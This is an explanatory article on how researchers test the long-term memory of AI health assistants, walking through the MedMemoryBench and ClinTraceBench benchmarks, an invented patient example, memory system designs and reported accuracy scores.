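# Testing the long-term memory of AI health assistants: specific facts, dates and current condition

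## What does a health assistant remember, and what is it asked to recall?

A health assistant is a program that uses a large language model to answer a person's questions about symptoms, test results, medicines and habits. A language model on its own doesn't retain information between conversations. Several assistants released since 2025 therefore include a memory system, which stores information from each conversation and passes some of it back to the model when the person asks a later question. Someone with diabetes or high blood pressure can then use the same assistant for months without repeating their whole history each time.

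This only helps if the stored information is right. An assistant that still lists a drug the patient stopped taking in September can give bad advice in October, even if its general medical information is accurate. Researchers test for such errors by giving the assistant a long series of dated conversations with one patient and then asking it, for example, which dose a doctor prescribed, when a symptom began, or what the patient takes now. A *session* is one dated conversation between a patient and an assistant or physician. The *patient dialogue history* is the ordered series of all sessions with one patient up to a given moment.

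### Which assistants keep memory

Ant Afu has the most direct link to this research. It is a Chinese health app owned by Ant Group, which operates the payment service Alipay. Ant Group says the app launched in June 2025 as AQ, and that by December it had 15 million monthly active users, who could keep health profiles for themselves and family members. In September 2026 the Chinese outlet 紫牛新闻 reported 150 million users and nearly 20 million health consultations in a single day (*蚂蚁阿福最新用户数达1.5亿*, 2026). The app also uses its stored information to send unprompted reminders, for instance that the user has eaten too little protein this week. Ant's chief executive, Han Xinyi, has described the goal as a personal health record that updates continuously from wearable devices, test reports and hospital records (凤凰网, *阿福用户已达1.5亿！蚂蚁CEO韩歆毅：AI更大价值是让人少生病、少生大病*, 2026).

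Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), at Zhejiang University and Ant Group, built *MedMemoryBench* from problems they met in this kind of deployment. They report that memory searches there often missed what was needed or returned far too much, and that these problems grew as memories accumulated.

OpenAI opened Health in ChatGPT to US users on 23 July 2026. More than 300 million people a week bring health questions to ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). Conversations about health can create memories for use in later chats. Connected hospital records and Apple Health data do not create memories directly, though ChatGPT can consult them. Users also have a profile of active conditions, current medications and family history, which they can edit by hand or by telling ChatGPT that they have stopped taking a drug, according to OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT*. OpenAI warns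 that a medication may remain listed after the user stops taking it, and asks people to keep anyone else's health information in a separate account or project.

Microsoft's Copilot Health, in preview for US subscribers to Microsoft 365, stores conversations for 18 months by default. It also keeps a Health Profile, which Microsoft's *About Copilot Health* describes as a high-level summary of information such as age, sex, health history and goals, not a complete record. Google's Health Coach, a paid feature for owners of Fitbit and Pixel watches, automatically saves what users share, and Google lists past conversations among the data it uses for fitness plans. Health Coach is a wellness product, and Google tells customers not to use it for a serious disease.

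Some companies have separated conversation from memory more strictly. When Anthropic introduced Claude for Healthcare in January 2026, it said that health data shared with Claude would stay out of the chatbot's memory (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Amazon's assistant for members of its One Medical clinics can draw on a patient's medical history, but its conversations do not automatically enter the medical record, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Amazon One Medical releases agentic health AI assistant for members*. A change that a patient mentions only in chat may therefore never reach the record.

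Good advice over a few visits does not show that an assistant can remember accurately over months. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (Liévin, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) compared AMIE, a Google research system, with 21 primary care physicians on 100 simulated cases, and specialists rated AMIE's treatment plans at least as highly as the physicians'. Each case had three visits, while a patient in MedMemoryBench has about a hundred sessions. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which draws on more than 200 studies, still lists long-term coherence in dialogue as an open problem.

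### An invented patient

Nora Bell is an invented patient whose short history shows most of what can go wrong. All the dates in it fall in one year.

| Session date | What Nora tells the assistant | Event date |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March | Her doctor started her on lisinopril for high blood pressure today, 10 mg a day | 10 March |
| 2 June | Her doctor raised the dose to 20 mg on 20 May | 20 May |
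| 14 July | Her father takes amlodipine, 5 mg a day, and his ankles are swelling | not given |
| 15 September | Her doctor stopped the lisinopril today because of a dry cough, with nothing in its place for now | 15 September |

The *event date* is the day something happened, and the *session date* is the day the patient reported it. In March and September the two dates are the same, so confusing them does no harm, but in June they are thirteen days apart.

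In the July session, Nora is talking about her father's drug, so the memory system also has to record whose health the fact describes. Researchers call this *subject attribution*.

### Writing, retrieving and answering

Between a session and an answer, a memory system goes through three steps. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MedGraph*, set them out as three functions. Let $s_t$ be the session at step $t$, $M_t$ the contents of memory after that session, and $q$ a question. Then

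$$M_t = \mathcal{U}(M_{t-1}, s_t), \qquad E = \mathcal{R}(M_t, q), \qquad \hat{a} = \mathcal{G}(q, E).$$

The writing step, $\mathcal{U}$, takes the old memory and the new session and produces an updated memory. Google described an early version of its coach that made this step visible to users by saving "Coach Notes" during conversations, such as past injuries or a preference for weights over bodyweight exercise. Writing happens before anyone asks the question, so the software has to select what to keep before it is clear what will matter. If it stores Nora's June report as "lisinopril 20 mg, 2 June" and discards the conversation, the date 20 May cannot be recovered.

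$\mathcal{R}$ is the retrieving step, which selects some of the stored material as evidence $E$. $\mathcal{G}$ is the *reader*, the language model that writes the answer $\hat{a}$ from the question and the evidence. The reader has no other information about the patient. A better reader may reason better about the evidence, but it cannot recover a date that the writing step dropped or a session that the retrieving step did not select. Zhang and colleagues keep the reader fixed when they compare memory systems, so that differences in the answers come from the memory.

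### The main kinds of memory system

The simplest design puts the patient's whole dialogue history in the model's context, the text it can read at once, and adds the question. Because this skips writing and retrieving memories, no information is lost before the model reads the history. But the model has to find one line among months of dialogue, and it has to process the whole history again for every question.

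Raw-text retrieval stores the sessions unchanged and fetches only the passages that match the question. BM25, a standard keyword method, ranks passages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. Embedding retrieval converts the passages and the question into lists of numbers and ranks the passages by how close they are in meaning to the question. The version that Zhang and colleagues tested passes the five closest chunks of dialogue to the reader. Neither method checks whether a passage is still true, so Nora's March session can match a question about her lisinopril just as well as her September session does.

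Other systems have a language model extract short facts from the conversation. Mem0 adds, updates or deletes these facts as new sessions arrive. MemOS stores them in an index for embedding search, A-Mem keeps them as linked notes, and LightMem compresses each stretch of conversation on one topic into time-stamped entries. Short facts are easier to search than long conversations, but updating them can lose information. If a system overwrites 10 mg with 20 mg, for example, it no longer has a record of Nora's first dose.

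Graph systems store facts and the connections between them. GraphRAG builds a network of entities, such as people, drugs and conditions, and writes summaries of closely connected groups. HippoRAG 2 uses a graph of phrases and passages to find relevant text. REMem stores time-stamped summaries and small factual statements in a graph that a model searches over several steps. Zhang and colleagues propose another graph system, MedGraph.

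Letta, formerly MemGPT, keeps a small core of memory in the model's context for every question and the rest in outside storage until the model searches for it. Allergies are a natural fit for the core, because a patient who asks about a sore throat may not think to mention them.

Microsoft's Health Profile and the medication list in ChatGPT look like such a core from the outside. But neither company's help page describes the underlying design, so benchmark scores for Letta or Mem0 can't be assumed to apply to Copilot or ChatGPT.

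### Three questions about Nora

MedMemoryBench contains six types of question. Three mainly test medical reasoning on top of memory. The other three test recall itself, and each tends to produce a characteristic kind of error.

*What was Nora's starting dose of lisinopril?* The answer is 10 mg. A typical wrong answer is 20 mg, her later dose, which is also in the record. This question tests *slot-level recall*. A slot is a single item in a patient's record, such as a drug's name, a dose or a test result, and the task is to return its exact value. Wang and colleagues call this type of question Entity Exact Match (EEM) and mark it by comparing text strings, so "a low dose" would score zero.

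*Temporal questions*, which MedMemoryBench scores as Temporal Location Accuracy (TLA), ask when something happened or what happened at a given time. An example is "When did Nora's dose go up?" The correct answer is 20 May, and the typical wrong answer is 2 June, the session date. A system that makes this mistake will also get her dose on 25 May wrong, answering 10 mg when she was already on 20 mg. Patients also often give relative dates, which the software has to work out from the session date. If Nora had said "two weeks ago" on 2 June, the software would have calculated 19 May, one day too early.

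*Current-status questions* ask for the patient's latest state or how the patient reached it, and MedMemoryBench scores them as State Update Accuracy (SUA). For example, the correct answer to "What does Nora take for her blood pressure now?" is nothing, because her doctor stopped the lisinopril on 15 September. The typical wrong answer is lisinopril, 20 mg a day, which is a *stale fact*, one that was once true but that a later event has replaced. Answering amlodipine, 5 mg, would be a mistake with a different cause, since that is her father's drug and was never hers. A full answer to how Nora's treatment has changed since March would need to include the start, the increase and the stop. An assistant that kept only the latest entry could report that she takes nothing now, but not what she took before.

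### Why medicine is harder than everyday chat

Before MedMemoryBench, the usual tests of conversational memory, such as LoCoMo and LongMemEval, used everyday conversations. Facts change in those conversations too, and an assistant should notice when someone moves house or changes jobs. Wang and colleagues argue that medical conversations require more, and three of their reasons apply directly to Nora's three questions.

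A health assistant needs to recall details more precisely than an assistant chatting about restaurants, where a near match is usually good enough. "Diffuse abdominal pain" and "right lower abdominal pain" share most of their words and much of their meaning, so both keyword and embedding search will tend to treat them as close matches. A doctor would distinguish them, because pain in the lower right may mean appendicitis.

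A medical memory has to keep old values and mark them as old. Wang and colleagues give the example of a patient whose fasting blood glucose rises from 7.2 to 9.8 mmol/L within a couple of days. Both readings are true for their dates, and a doctor would want to know about the rise. A new drug dose does replace the old one, but the old dose is still true for its period. Nora, for example, took 10 mg from 10 March until 20 May. If the assistant deleted each fact when a newer one replaced it, it could more easily answer what Nora takes now, but it couldn't answer what dose she started on.

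The last reason is that some clinical facts matter far more than others. An assistant that forgets Nora likes to walk in the morning will give her a slightly worse exercise plan, but one that forgets a severe drug allergy could recommend something that puts her in hospital. Wang and colleagues want memory systems to give facts like the allergy strict priority, which a system that ranks everything by similarity to the question won't necessarily do. Ordinary accuracy scores don't reflect the difference either, because they count forgetting the allergy and forgetting the morning walk as one wrong answer each.

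## How are the test histories and questions made?

A memory test needs a long dialogue history with one patient and questions with known correct answers. Real conversations rarely provide both. People tell a health assistant about their illnesses, jobs and families, and removing their names doesn't make months of such detail anonymous. A company that holds these conversations usually can't publish them, so other researchers couldn't rerun a test built on them.

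Correct answers are also hard to establish from real conversations. If a patient tells an assistant that her doctor raised her dose "a while back", nobody reading the conversation can tell whether that happened on 20 May. Patients forget numbers and leave things out. Hospital records fill some of these gaps, but they may contain little about what a patient does at home.

Researchers avoid both problems by starting with the events and generating the conversation from them. Wang and colleagues invented a year of illness for each patient in MedMemoryBench and had language models act out the conversations. *ClinTraceBench* (Wang, Zhao and Zhao, 2026) takes its events from real hospital records.

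### MedMemoryBench: a scripted year for 20 patients

Wang and colleagues began with 20 patient profiles based on de-identified data from Ant Afu, including visit records and medication histories. Each patient has a different chronic condition, such as type 2 diabetes, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A language model made up each patient's family, job and habits, which adds variety and makes the profiles harder to link to real people. The team chose conditions that need long follow-up, so the mix doesn't match how common each disease is in the population.

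For each profile, they then generated a report on one year of illness and treatment, and physicians checked it. The year can include a period of misdiagnosis, a complication or a rehabilitation plan. They split the report into about 100 dated events and joined these in an *event graph*, which links an event to any later event it helped to cause. In Nora's case, one link would run from starting lisinopril to the dry cough, and another from the cough to her doctor's decision to stop the drug. Because the graph fixes the order of events, a simulated patient shouldn't complain of a side effect before taking the drug.

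The team planted *trap events* at the start of each graph, 120 in total and six per patient on average. A trap event is a constraint specific to one patient, such as an allergy, a past illness, a tight budget or a strong preference, that the assistant will need in order to answer a later question. For example, one patient with diabetes uses an insulin pump and has a history of sulfonamide allergy. A later question might concern glimepiride, a diabetes drug from a chemically related family. Wang and colleagues want the assistant to recall the allergy and consider whether it matters for this particular drug, rather than refuse automatically.

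Two language-model agents act out the sessions. The patient agent follows the event graph and opens each session with the latest event, and the physician agent asks questions and responds. After each session, the software saves a short summary of the topic, time and event, and passes it to the agents in later sessions so that they don't contradict themselves.

The first patient in the dataset, for example, is a programmer who already takes diabetes medication. In the first session he describes blurred vision, thirst at night and losing about 5 kg in two months. In the second he says he went to a community clinic "the other day", where his HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, was 9.2%. He can't remember his fasting glucose, only that it was high. According to the event graph, the clinic has wrongly classified his illness as early type 2 diabetes. By the third session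 he is taking 1,500 mg of metformin a day with a second drug, and his doctor is avoiding one family of antibiotics because of an allergy risk. These three sessions include an exact value to recall, a clinic visit that happened before the patient reported it, a diagnosis that will need correcting and a constraint that may matter months later.

Each patient has 101 sessions, for a total of 2,020. A session has about eight exchanges and averages about 10,300 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). These sessions make up the Efficient setting. The Mixed setting adds about 200 distracting sessions per patient.

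### Questions that general medical knowledge can't answer

A language model can sometimes use its general medical knowledge to answer a question about a patient without remembering anything about them. Nora's starting dose of lisinopril is therefore a poor test of memory, because 10 mg a day is the usual starting dose for high blood pressure and a model could guess it. It could probably also guess that she stopped because of a dry cough, which is a well-known side effect, but it couldn't guess that her dose went up on 20 May.

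Wang and colleagues used three more agents to find facts like that date and write questions about them. The Trap Agent searches the memories saved from the sessions for sensitive and highly specific facts, including allergies, medication records and changes in test results. It especially looks for facts that clash with standard medical advice. For example, standard advice on an infection might include an antibiotic that the programmer should avoid. The Query Agent then writes a question that a model can answer only by using the fact. A Critique Agent checks that the question is unique, that its answer traces back to the stored memories and that the medical wording is sound.

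Some questions that ask for advice also come with a "common wrong answer", the generic advice a model might give without remembering the patient. An answer that matches it scores zero, even if it would be reasonable for most people.

The result is 1,939 questions, or about 97 per patient.

| Question type | Questions | What the assistant has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Entity Exact Match (EEM) | 400 | Return an exact name or value |
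| Temporal Location Accuracy (TLA) | 374 | Say when something happened, or what happened at a given time |
| State Update Accuracy (SUA) | 195 | Give the latest state, or how it changed |
| Multiple choice | 398 | Pick the options that fit this patient |
| Inference generation | 381 | Give advice that respects the patient's constraints |
| Multi-hop clinical deduction | 191 | Connect three to five remembered facts in a chain of causes |

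The three recall types at the top make up almost exactly half of the questions. Each patient has only about ten current-status (SUA) questions, half as many as exact-fact questions, so the SUA scores are less precise than the others.

Thirteen licensed physicians from Ant's health business checked the material. Before the agents wrote any dialogue, the physicians corrected implausible disease courses and wrong doses, and added tests or complications that a real patient would probably have had. Afterwards, they compared each answer with the dialogue, standardised drug names and units, and marked questions that were ambiguous or too easy. They could also revise an earlier dialogue if it contradicted a later one.

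Each physician first labelled 50 questions alone, then discussed the results with the group to agree on a standard. Four of the physicians, each with more than five years of clinical experience, later audited samples of the work. Wang and colleagues don't report how many questions the physicians changed or how often two physicians agreed on the same question, so it's hard to tell how many errors remain.

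### Asking questions while the history is still growing

The simplest way to run a memory test is to feed in the whole history, let the system build its memory, and then ask everything at once. Wang and colleagues think this is a poor match for real use, where people ask questions in March without waiting for December's sessions. Their *streaming protocol* works as follows:

1. The memory system receives the patient's sessions one at a time, in date order.
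2. After every ten sessions there is a checkpoint, where the researchers ask the questions assigned to that point.
3. The reader answers using only the memory built so far, and each answer scores 1 or 0.
4. The system takes in the next ten sessions, and the cycle repeats.

Let $N$ be the number of sessions for patient $p$, and $\Delta$ the gap between checkpoints, which is 10. $M_t$ is the memory after session $t$, as before, and $Q_t$ is the set of questions for that checkpoint. The full test for one patient is

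$$\text{StreamEval}(p, \Delta) = \bigcup_{k=1}^{\lfloor N/\Delta \rfloor} \text{Evaluate}(M_{k\Delta}, Q_{k\Delta}).$$

The union sign means the researchers pool the results from all the checkpoints. With 101 sessions, there are $\lfloor 101/10 \rfloor = 10$ checkpoints, at sessions 10, 20 and so on up to 100, with none after the last session.

A second formula prevents the researchers from asking about something that hasn't come up yet. Let $\text{src}(q)$ be the set of facts that someone needs to answer question $q$. Then

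$$\max\{\text{session}(f) : f \in \text{src}(q)\} \le t \quad \text{for every } q \in Q_t.$$

All the facts needed to answer the question must come from session $t$ or earlier. If the latest of them appears in session $m$, the first checkpoint where the question can appear is session $10\lceil m/10 \rceil$.

Nora's four sessions are too few to reach a checkpoint, so suppose she talks to her assistant more often, and the sessions of 10 March, 2 June, 14 July and 15 September are numbers 3, 14, 19 and 27. At the second checkpoint, $k = 2$ and $t = 20$, and the memory $M_{20}$ holds whatever the system kept from sessions 1 to 20.

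| Possible question | Latest source session | Allowed at session 20? | Correct answer at session 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was Nora's starting dose of lisinopril? | 3 | Yes | 10 mg a day |
| When did her dose go up? | 14 | Yes | 20 May |
| What does she take for her blood pressure now? | 14 | Yes | Lisinopril, 20 mg a day |
| Why did her doctor stop the lisinopril? | 27 | No, not until session 30 | None yet |

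Suppose the assistant answers "10 mg", "2 June" and "lisinopril, 20 mg a day". It scores 1, 0 and 1. The second answer is wrong because it gives the date of the session instead of the date of the event. The assistant then takes in sessions 21 to 30. When the researchers ask again what Nora takes now, the correct answer is "nothing".

The formula doesn't guarantee that a current-status answer is still right. Session 14 also comes before session 30, so the formula would allow someone to reuse the old answer, 20 mg a day, at the third checkpoint, after her doctor had stopped the drug. The question writers and the physicians have to catch such mistakes.

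Testing only at the end would miss some serious errors. For example, an assistant might never register the increase of 20 May and list Nora's dose as 10 mg all summer. If researchers asked for her current treatment only in December, it could still correctly answer "nothing" and get full marks. Processing the whole year before answering any questions can also make the task easier, because later events show which facts have been replaced.

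One system in MedMemoryBench, HippoRAG 2, didn't fully follow the streaming procedure. It normally indexes a whole collection of documents at once, and updating its graph after every session would have taken too long. Wang and colleagues therefore stored its sessions as plain text and built the graph in a single batch after the last one. Its scores are probably closer to those from a build-first test, which makes them harder to compare with the other systems' scores.

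A drawback of streaming is that later checkpoints use different questions, so a fall in accuracy could mean that the memory got worse or just that the questions got harder. To distinguish between these, Zhang and colleagues, who ran the same protocol on 967 of the questions, repeated 105 early questions after the full history. They chose only EEM and TLA questions so that they could keep the reference answers unchanged. Nora's starting dose, for example, is the same in December as in March, but her current treatment may have changed.

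### ClinTraceBench: conversations made from hospital records

Wang, Zhao and Zhao started from MIMIC-IV, a de-identified database of hospital records that researchers can use after completing training and signing a data agreement. They sampled 400 of its 364,627 patients, 100 each for diabetes, high blood pressure, chronic kidney disease and coronary artery disease. They balanced simple, medium and complex histories within each disease. Every patient had at least two admissions more than a week apart, five lab results and two prescriptions.

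They extracted events from each record, including results from a fixed list of 18 lab tests, and gave every event an identifier. A language model turned the events into a dialogue between patient and clinician covering all the visits, using fixed templates for items such as dates, values and drug names. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the four models they later tested, wrote most of the dialogues. A program then checked each dialogue against the record. Fifteen patients' dialogues failed, which left 385.

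A program picks a recorded event and works out the correct answer from the structured data. Sonnet 4.6 then phrases the question in ordinary language. If an assistant gets a creatinine result wrong, a researcher can use the identifier to find the turn in the dialogue and the original lab entry. In MedMemoryBench, a researcher can trace the error only to an invented event.

There are 6,271 questions in nine tasks.

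| Task | What the model has to do | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Return a lab value for a given test and date | 1,500 |
| T2 | Say how a lab value changed over two to five visits, and by how much | 889 |
| T3 | Say whether the physician linked a finding to a diagnosis | 600 |
| T4 | List the earlier findings that support a later diagnosis | 53 |
| T5 | Say whether the record contradicts itself | 495 |
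| T6 | Compare two patients, for example by their highest lab value | 700 |
| T7 | Choose the documented treatment from four options | 400 |
| T8 | Say whether a lab value rose, fell or stayed similar after a treatment | 134 |
| T9 | Recognise that the dialogue doesn't contain the answer | 1,500 |

T1 is the closest match to slot-level recall. Its answers are very hard to guess, since models that saw only the question got fewer than 1% of the lab values right. T2 partly tests knowledge of current status because its questions are about how something changed, but no task is simply to give the patient's latest state. No task has a date as its answer either, and in T1 the date is already in the question. ClinTraceBench therefore can't replace MedMemoryBench as a test of whether an assistant knows when something happened.

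T9 tests *abstention*, which means saying that there isn't enough information to answer. Wang, Zhao and Zhao wrote these questions about events that are in the hospital record but that the generated dialogue left out. For example, a patient may have had a potassium test on the day in question, but if the dialogue doesn't mention it, the only correct response is to abstain. T1 and T9 together account for nearly half of all the questions, so they have a large effect on any score pooled across the whole benchmark.

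Before a question entered the test, a program recalculated its answer from the raw record and checked that the wording didn't give the answer away. The three researchers then checked a sample of 370 questions by hand and agreed with the automatic answer on 366, or 98.92%. Of the other four, three were in T9 and one was in T7. This is good evidence that the answers match the records, but the researchers did the audit themselves and didn't check whether the dialogues sound like real patients.

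ClinTraceBench also differs from MedMemoryBench in when systems build their memory. Wang, Zhao and Zhao run the complete dialogue once through systems that extract memories, such as Mem0 and A-Mem, and then ask all the questions. They leave updating memory over time to future work.

ClinTraceBench's histories are much shorter too. The median patient has 10 visits, and the median dialogue is about 13,700 characters long. A single session in MedMemoryBench is longer than most complete patient histories in ClinTraceBench. A model can therefore read a whole ClinTraceBench history at once fairly easily, while a year of MedMemoryBench sessions is about a million tokens.

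Other teams have made longer histories from clinical records. *MedLoCoMo* (2026) also turns MIMIC-IV records into dialogues, for 100 patients with about 30 sessions and 74,500 tokens each. Its questions cover single admissions, links between admissions, and things the record doesn't contain. *MedCache* (2026) tests memory directly on the records of 91 patients, without turning them into dialogues. These records span 5.8 years on average and hold an average of 2,125 lab measurements per patient from 88 different tests, or about 24 readings per test. A question such as "What was her creatinine?" therefore needs a date to have a single answer.

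### What each route gains and loses

Test histories built from hospital records contain real values, and a program can recalculate the answers. Real patients' results also rise and fall in ways a scriptwriter might not think of. But the conversation mostly presents the record, and few patients recite an exact lab value with its date. Hospitals normally log a test on the day it happens, so these histories probably include few late reports like Nora's in June. They probably also include little of what happens between admissions, such as a patient quietly stopping a drug at home.

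The dialogue in ClinTraceBench still adds connections that a plain table of events doesn't spell out, such as a physician linking a finding to a diagnosis. In a small pilot, Wang, Zhao and Zhao gave a model a table of the same events, but they couldn't run T3, T4 and T5 on it in the same way because those tasks test such connections.

MedMemoryBench is closer to how people use a health assistant. Its patients come back about twice a week for a year, describe symptoms loosely, change treatments and sometimes receive a wrong diagnosis that a later doctor corrects. The designers can also mention an allergy in the first weeks and ask about it 90 sessions later, which they couldn't arrange with real records. However, the facts have no outside check. Language models wrote most of the content, and an answer counts as correct if it matches the script and a physician found it plausible.

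Data about invented patients is also easier to share. Anyone can download MedMemoryBench's dialogues for research. For ClinTraceBench, researchers can download the questions, the answers and all the models' responses, but not the dialogues, because MIMIC-IV's licence forbids sharing them. Another team would need its own access to MIMIC-IV to regenerate the dialogues, and the wording might differ.

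## Can assistants recall a specific clinical fact?

The best memory systems in MedMemoryBench answered only about six in ten slot-level recall questions correctly, even though this task looks like the easiest of the three. The assistant only has to find one value in the patient's history and repeat it.

### Marking a short answer

For exact-fact (EEM) questions, Wang and colleagues instruct the reader to answer briefly and directly with the name or value, without explanation. A program then compares the answer with the reference text.

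This method takes little computing power and always gives the same answer the same mark. It also rewards exactness, which matters for doses, so 15 mg scores zero if the correct answer is 10 mg. But a program that only compares text can reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. If the reference answer for Nora's starting dose is "10 mg", a program that requires the whole answer to match will reject "ten milligrams" and even "10 mg a day". A program that only looks for the reference text somewhere in the answer will accept "10 mg at first, then 20 mg", which is correct, but also "either 10 mg or 20 mg", which doesn't answer the question. It would even accept "110 mg", because that contains the characters "10 mg".

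Wang and colleagues don't say which rule they used, but Mem0's results suggest the looser one. Mem0 got 44.0% of the EEM questions right, yet the average word overlap between its answers and the reference answers was 10.4%. If the correct answers had been identical to the reference answers, each would have had 100% overlap, and the average would have been at least 44%. However, the 10.4% could be a misprint, since a similar measure based on characters was 57.2%.

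### Scores over a year of conversations

The table shows the percentage of EEM questions that each system answered correctly in the Efficient setting, which has no distracting sessions. Wang and colleagues ran the test once with GPT-5.1 and once with Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The table adds two systems: MemRL, which uses reinforcement learning to choose among its memories, and MIRIX, which sorts memories into five separate stores.

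| Memory system | GPT-5.1 | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
| Letta | 58.95 | 44.91 |
| MemOS | 58.50 | 61.50 |
| MemRL | 55.00 | 56.00 |
| Embedding retrieval | 51.75 | 61.25 |
| Dialogue in context, up to 128,000 tokens | 50.64 | 48.20 |
| MIRIX | 49.75 | 44.78 |
| LightMem | 49.25 | 49.00 |
| A-Mem | 46.00 | 52.00 |
| Mem0 | 44.00 | 37.24 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 43.50 | 48.85 |
| GraphRAG | 37.50 | 34.00 |
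| BM25 | 36.70 | 38.50 |
| REMem | 32.50 | 45.78 |

A score near 50% on 400 questions could be about five points higher or lower by chance, depending on which questions were chosen. Letta and MemOS are therefore tied with GPT-5.1 but clearly ahead of Mem0 and BM25.

Wang and colleagues attribute much of Letta's success to its core memory, which is always in the model's context. But when they switched the model to Qwen3-235B, Letta's score on exact facts fell by 14 points and it came ninth of the 13, while MemOS came first. Letta uses the model to manage its memory as well as to answer, so the new model may also have stored different things. The evidence that MemOS is good at exact facts is stronger, because it did well with both models.

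Embedding retrieval, which only splits up the dialogue and searches it, also did well. It beat Mem0, A-Mem and all three graph systems with both models. BM25 searches the same kind of raw text but scored 15 points lower with GPT-5.1, probably because a patient with diabetes mentions glucose and metformin in many sessions, so matching those words does little to identify the right passage.

### How much should one memory hold?

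Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference between systems to *granularity*, the size of each memory entry. They argue that Mem0 breaks information into many small entries and loses the context that connects them, while MIRIX puts so much into each entry that the right one becomes hard to find. They describe the entries in A-Mem, MemOS and Letta as medium-sized. With GPT-5.1, Letta and MemOS had the highest average scores among the memory systems across all six question types, followed by MemRL and then A-Mem. Mem0 and MIRIX scored lower than all four.

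A memory entry from Nora's June session could be too small or too large. The entry "dose: 20 mg" leaves out the drug and the date. A much larger entry might cover everything she said that day, including her diet, her sleep and the new dose. Embedding search turns that whole entry into one list of numbers, and the dose has only a small effect on them, so a question about her dose might match a different session better. An entry such as "Nora's doctor raised her lisinopril from 10 mg to 20 mg a day on 20 May" avoids both problems.

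Wang and colleagues also varied the size of the text chunks and the number of memories each system retrieved. Larger chunks generally helped, but the extra text could also make the important fact harder to notice. LightMem improved when it retrieved ten memories instead of two, then got worse at twenty.

The EEM scores fit this account only partly. MemOS and Letta led with GPT-5.1, as expected, but A-Mem scored below MIRIX. Embedding retrieval beat both, even though its chunks can be as long as 4,096 tokens. A-Mem did much better on questions that require reasoning over several facts, so the context in a medium-sized entry may help more with that reasoning than with looking up a single value. The systems also differ in how they update and search their memories, and comparing complete systems can't separate those effects from the effect of entry size.

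### Lab values and treatments

ClinTraceBench offers a cleaner comparison because the same models answer the same questions from different versions of one patient's history. Two of its tasks test recall of single facts. T1 covers lab values, and T7 covers treatments in a multiple-choice format with four options. Wang, Zhao and Zhao tested DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the four models.

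| What the model received | Lab values (T1) | Treatments (T7) |
|---|---|---|
| Structured timeline: a table of events by visit | 89–92% | 51–69% |
| Full dialogue | 78–84% | 87–97% |
| The five visits closest to the question, by embedding search | 74–80% | 86–94% |
| Mem0 | 49–52% | 54–73% |
| A-Mem | 42–49% | 44–65% |
| Summary of about 500 tokens | 35–36% | 35–51% |
| Last visit only | 12–16% | 14–37% |
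| No history | 0–1% | 1–26% |

All four models found lab values more accurately in the table of events than in the full dialogue. Wang, Zhao and Zhao attribute this to less noise around each value. A T1 question names a test and a date, and a table can show both right next to the result. In the dialogue, the same result may be in a sentence with other results or in a discussion of what to do next. DeepSeek-V3 processed only about 7% fewer tokens with the table than with the dialogue, so the advantage seems to come mostly from the table's layout rather than its length.

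On treatment questions, scores were 26 to 45 points lower with the table than with the dialogue, depending on the model. Wang, Zhao and Zhao don't explain this result. One likely reason is that a treatment question depends on what the treatment was for. A clinician would normally mention this in conversation, but a row that lists propranolol doesn't show whether the patient took it for high blood pressure, migraine or a tremor. The table may also have left out details of some treatments. The results don't distinguish between these explanations.

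The researchers marked the T7 answers again with a more lenient program, which accepted either the option's letter or its full text. No strategy's score changed, so the marking probably didn't cause the low scores.

A model can also get a quarter of the T7 questions right by guessing, which makes the two columns hard to compare. Suppose a model knows the answer to a fraction $k$ of the questions and guesses the rest. Its accuracy $a$ is then

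$$a = k + \frac{1-k}{4}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = \frac{a - 0.25}{0.75}.$$

Mem0's average T7 score was 64.2%, which gives $k \approx 52\%$. That is almost the same as its 51% average on lab values, so Mem0 probably remembered treatments no better than lab values. For the full dialogue, $k$ is about 91%, and for the table it is about 48%. These figures are rough because models sometimes decline to guess. Haiku, for example, scored only 1% on T7 without any history.

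Mem0's lab scores hardly changed across the four models. DeepSeek-V3 had prepared the memories for all of them, so they worked from the same stored facts. The summary did even worse on lab values, probably because a patient with ten visits can easily have more results than fit in its 500 tokens.

Embedding retrieval looks much better in ClinTraceBench than in MedMemoryBench, mainly because the histories are shorter. The median ClinTraceBench patient has ten visits, so retrieving five visits covers half of the history. In MedMemoryBench, retrieving five chunks of 4,096 tokens covers about 2% of a full year's history. A health assistant that talks to someone twice a week will soon have a history closer in length to those in MedMemoryBench.

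### One visit or several

Some facts appear in a single conversation, while others have to be pieced together from several. *Synthesis and Evaluation of Long-term History-aware Medical Dialogue* (Hu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) introduces MediLongChat, a dataset for comparing the two. It covers the lives of 80 invented patients, each with about 18 consultations and 50,200 tokens. People checked the list of diseases and complications behind the histories, including whether the timing was plausible. A language model then wrote each consultation separately, using the patient's profile and the details of one illness, and the researchers put the consultations in date order. Writing them separately kept details from leaking between visits, but the model couldn't refer back to what the patient had said before.

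The same group gives an example patient in a paper on a memory system, Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryART*. She had chickenpox in 1980, breast cancer in 1998 and a sprained wrist in 2005. The three tasks are:

- **Within one dialogue:** "What disease did the patient contract on 2005-06-14?" The model receives only that consultation, and the answer is a sprained wrist.
- **Across dialogues:** "How many years passed between Chickenpox and Breast Cancer?" The answer is 18 years. Other questions in this group ask about the order of events, changes in treatment, or whether the patient ever had a certain condition.
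- **Over the whole history:** The patient now has a persistent headache, and the model has to choose the most likely cause from several options. The correct choice is a brain metastasis from the earlier breast cancer.

Hu and colleagues tested five models without any added memory system. On the first task, scores ranged from 23.3 for GPT-4o mini to 33.5 for DeepSeek-R1. Across dialogues, they ranged from 16.5 for ERNIE-4.5-turbo to 24.3 for GPT-4o mini, the only model that did slightly better than on the first task. Questions about dates and durations have no separate score. On the multiple-choice task, four models got 80% and GPT-4.1 mini got 83.75%, a difference of only three questions if there was one question per patient, as these figures suggest. Hu and colleagues don't report scores without the history, so it isn't clear how much of the 80% comes from memory and how much from medical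 knowledge.

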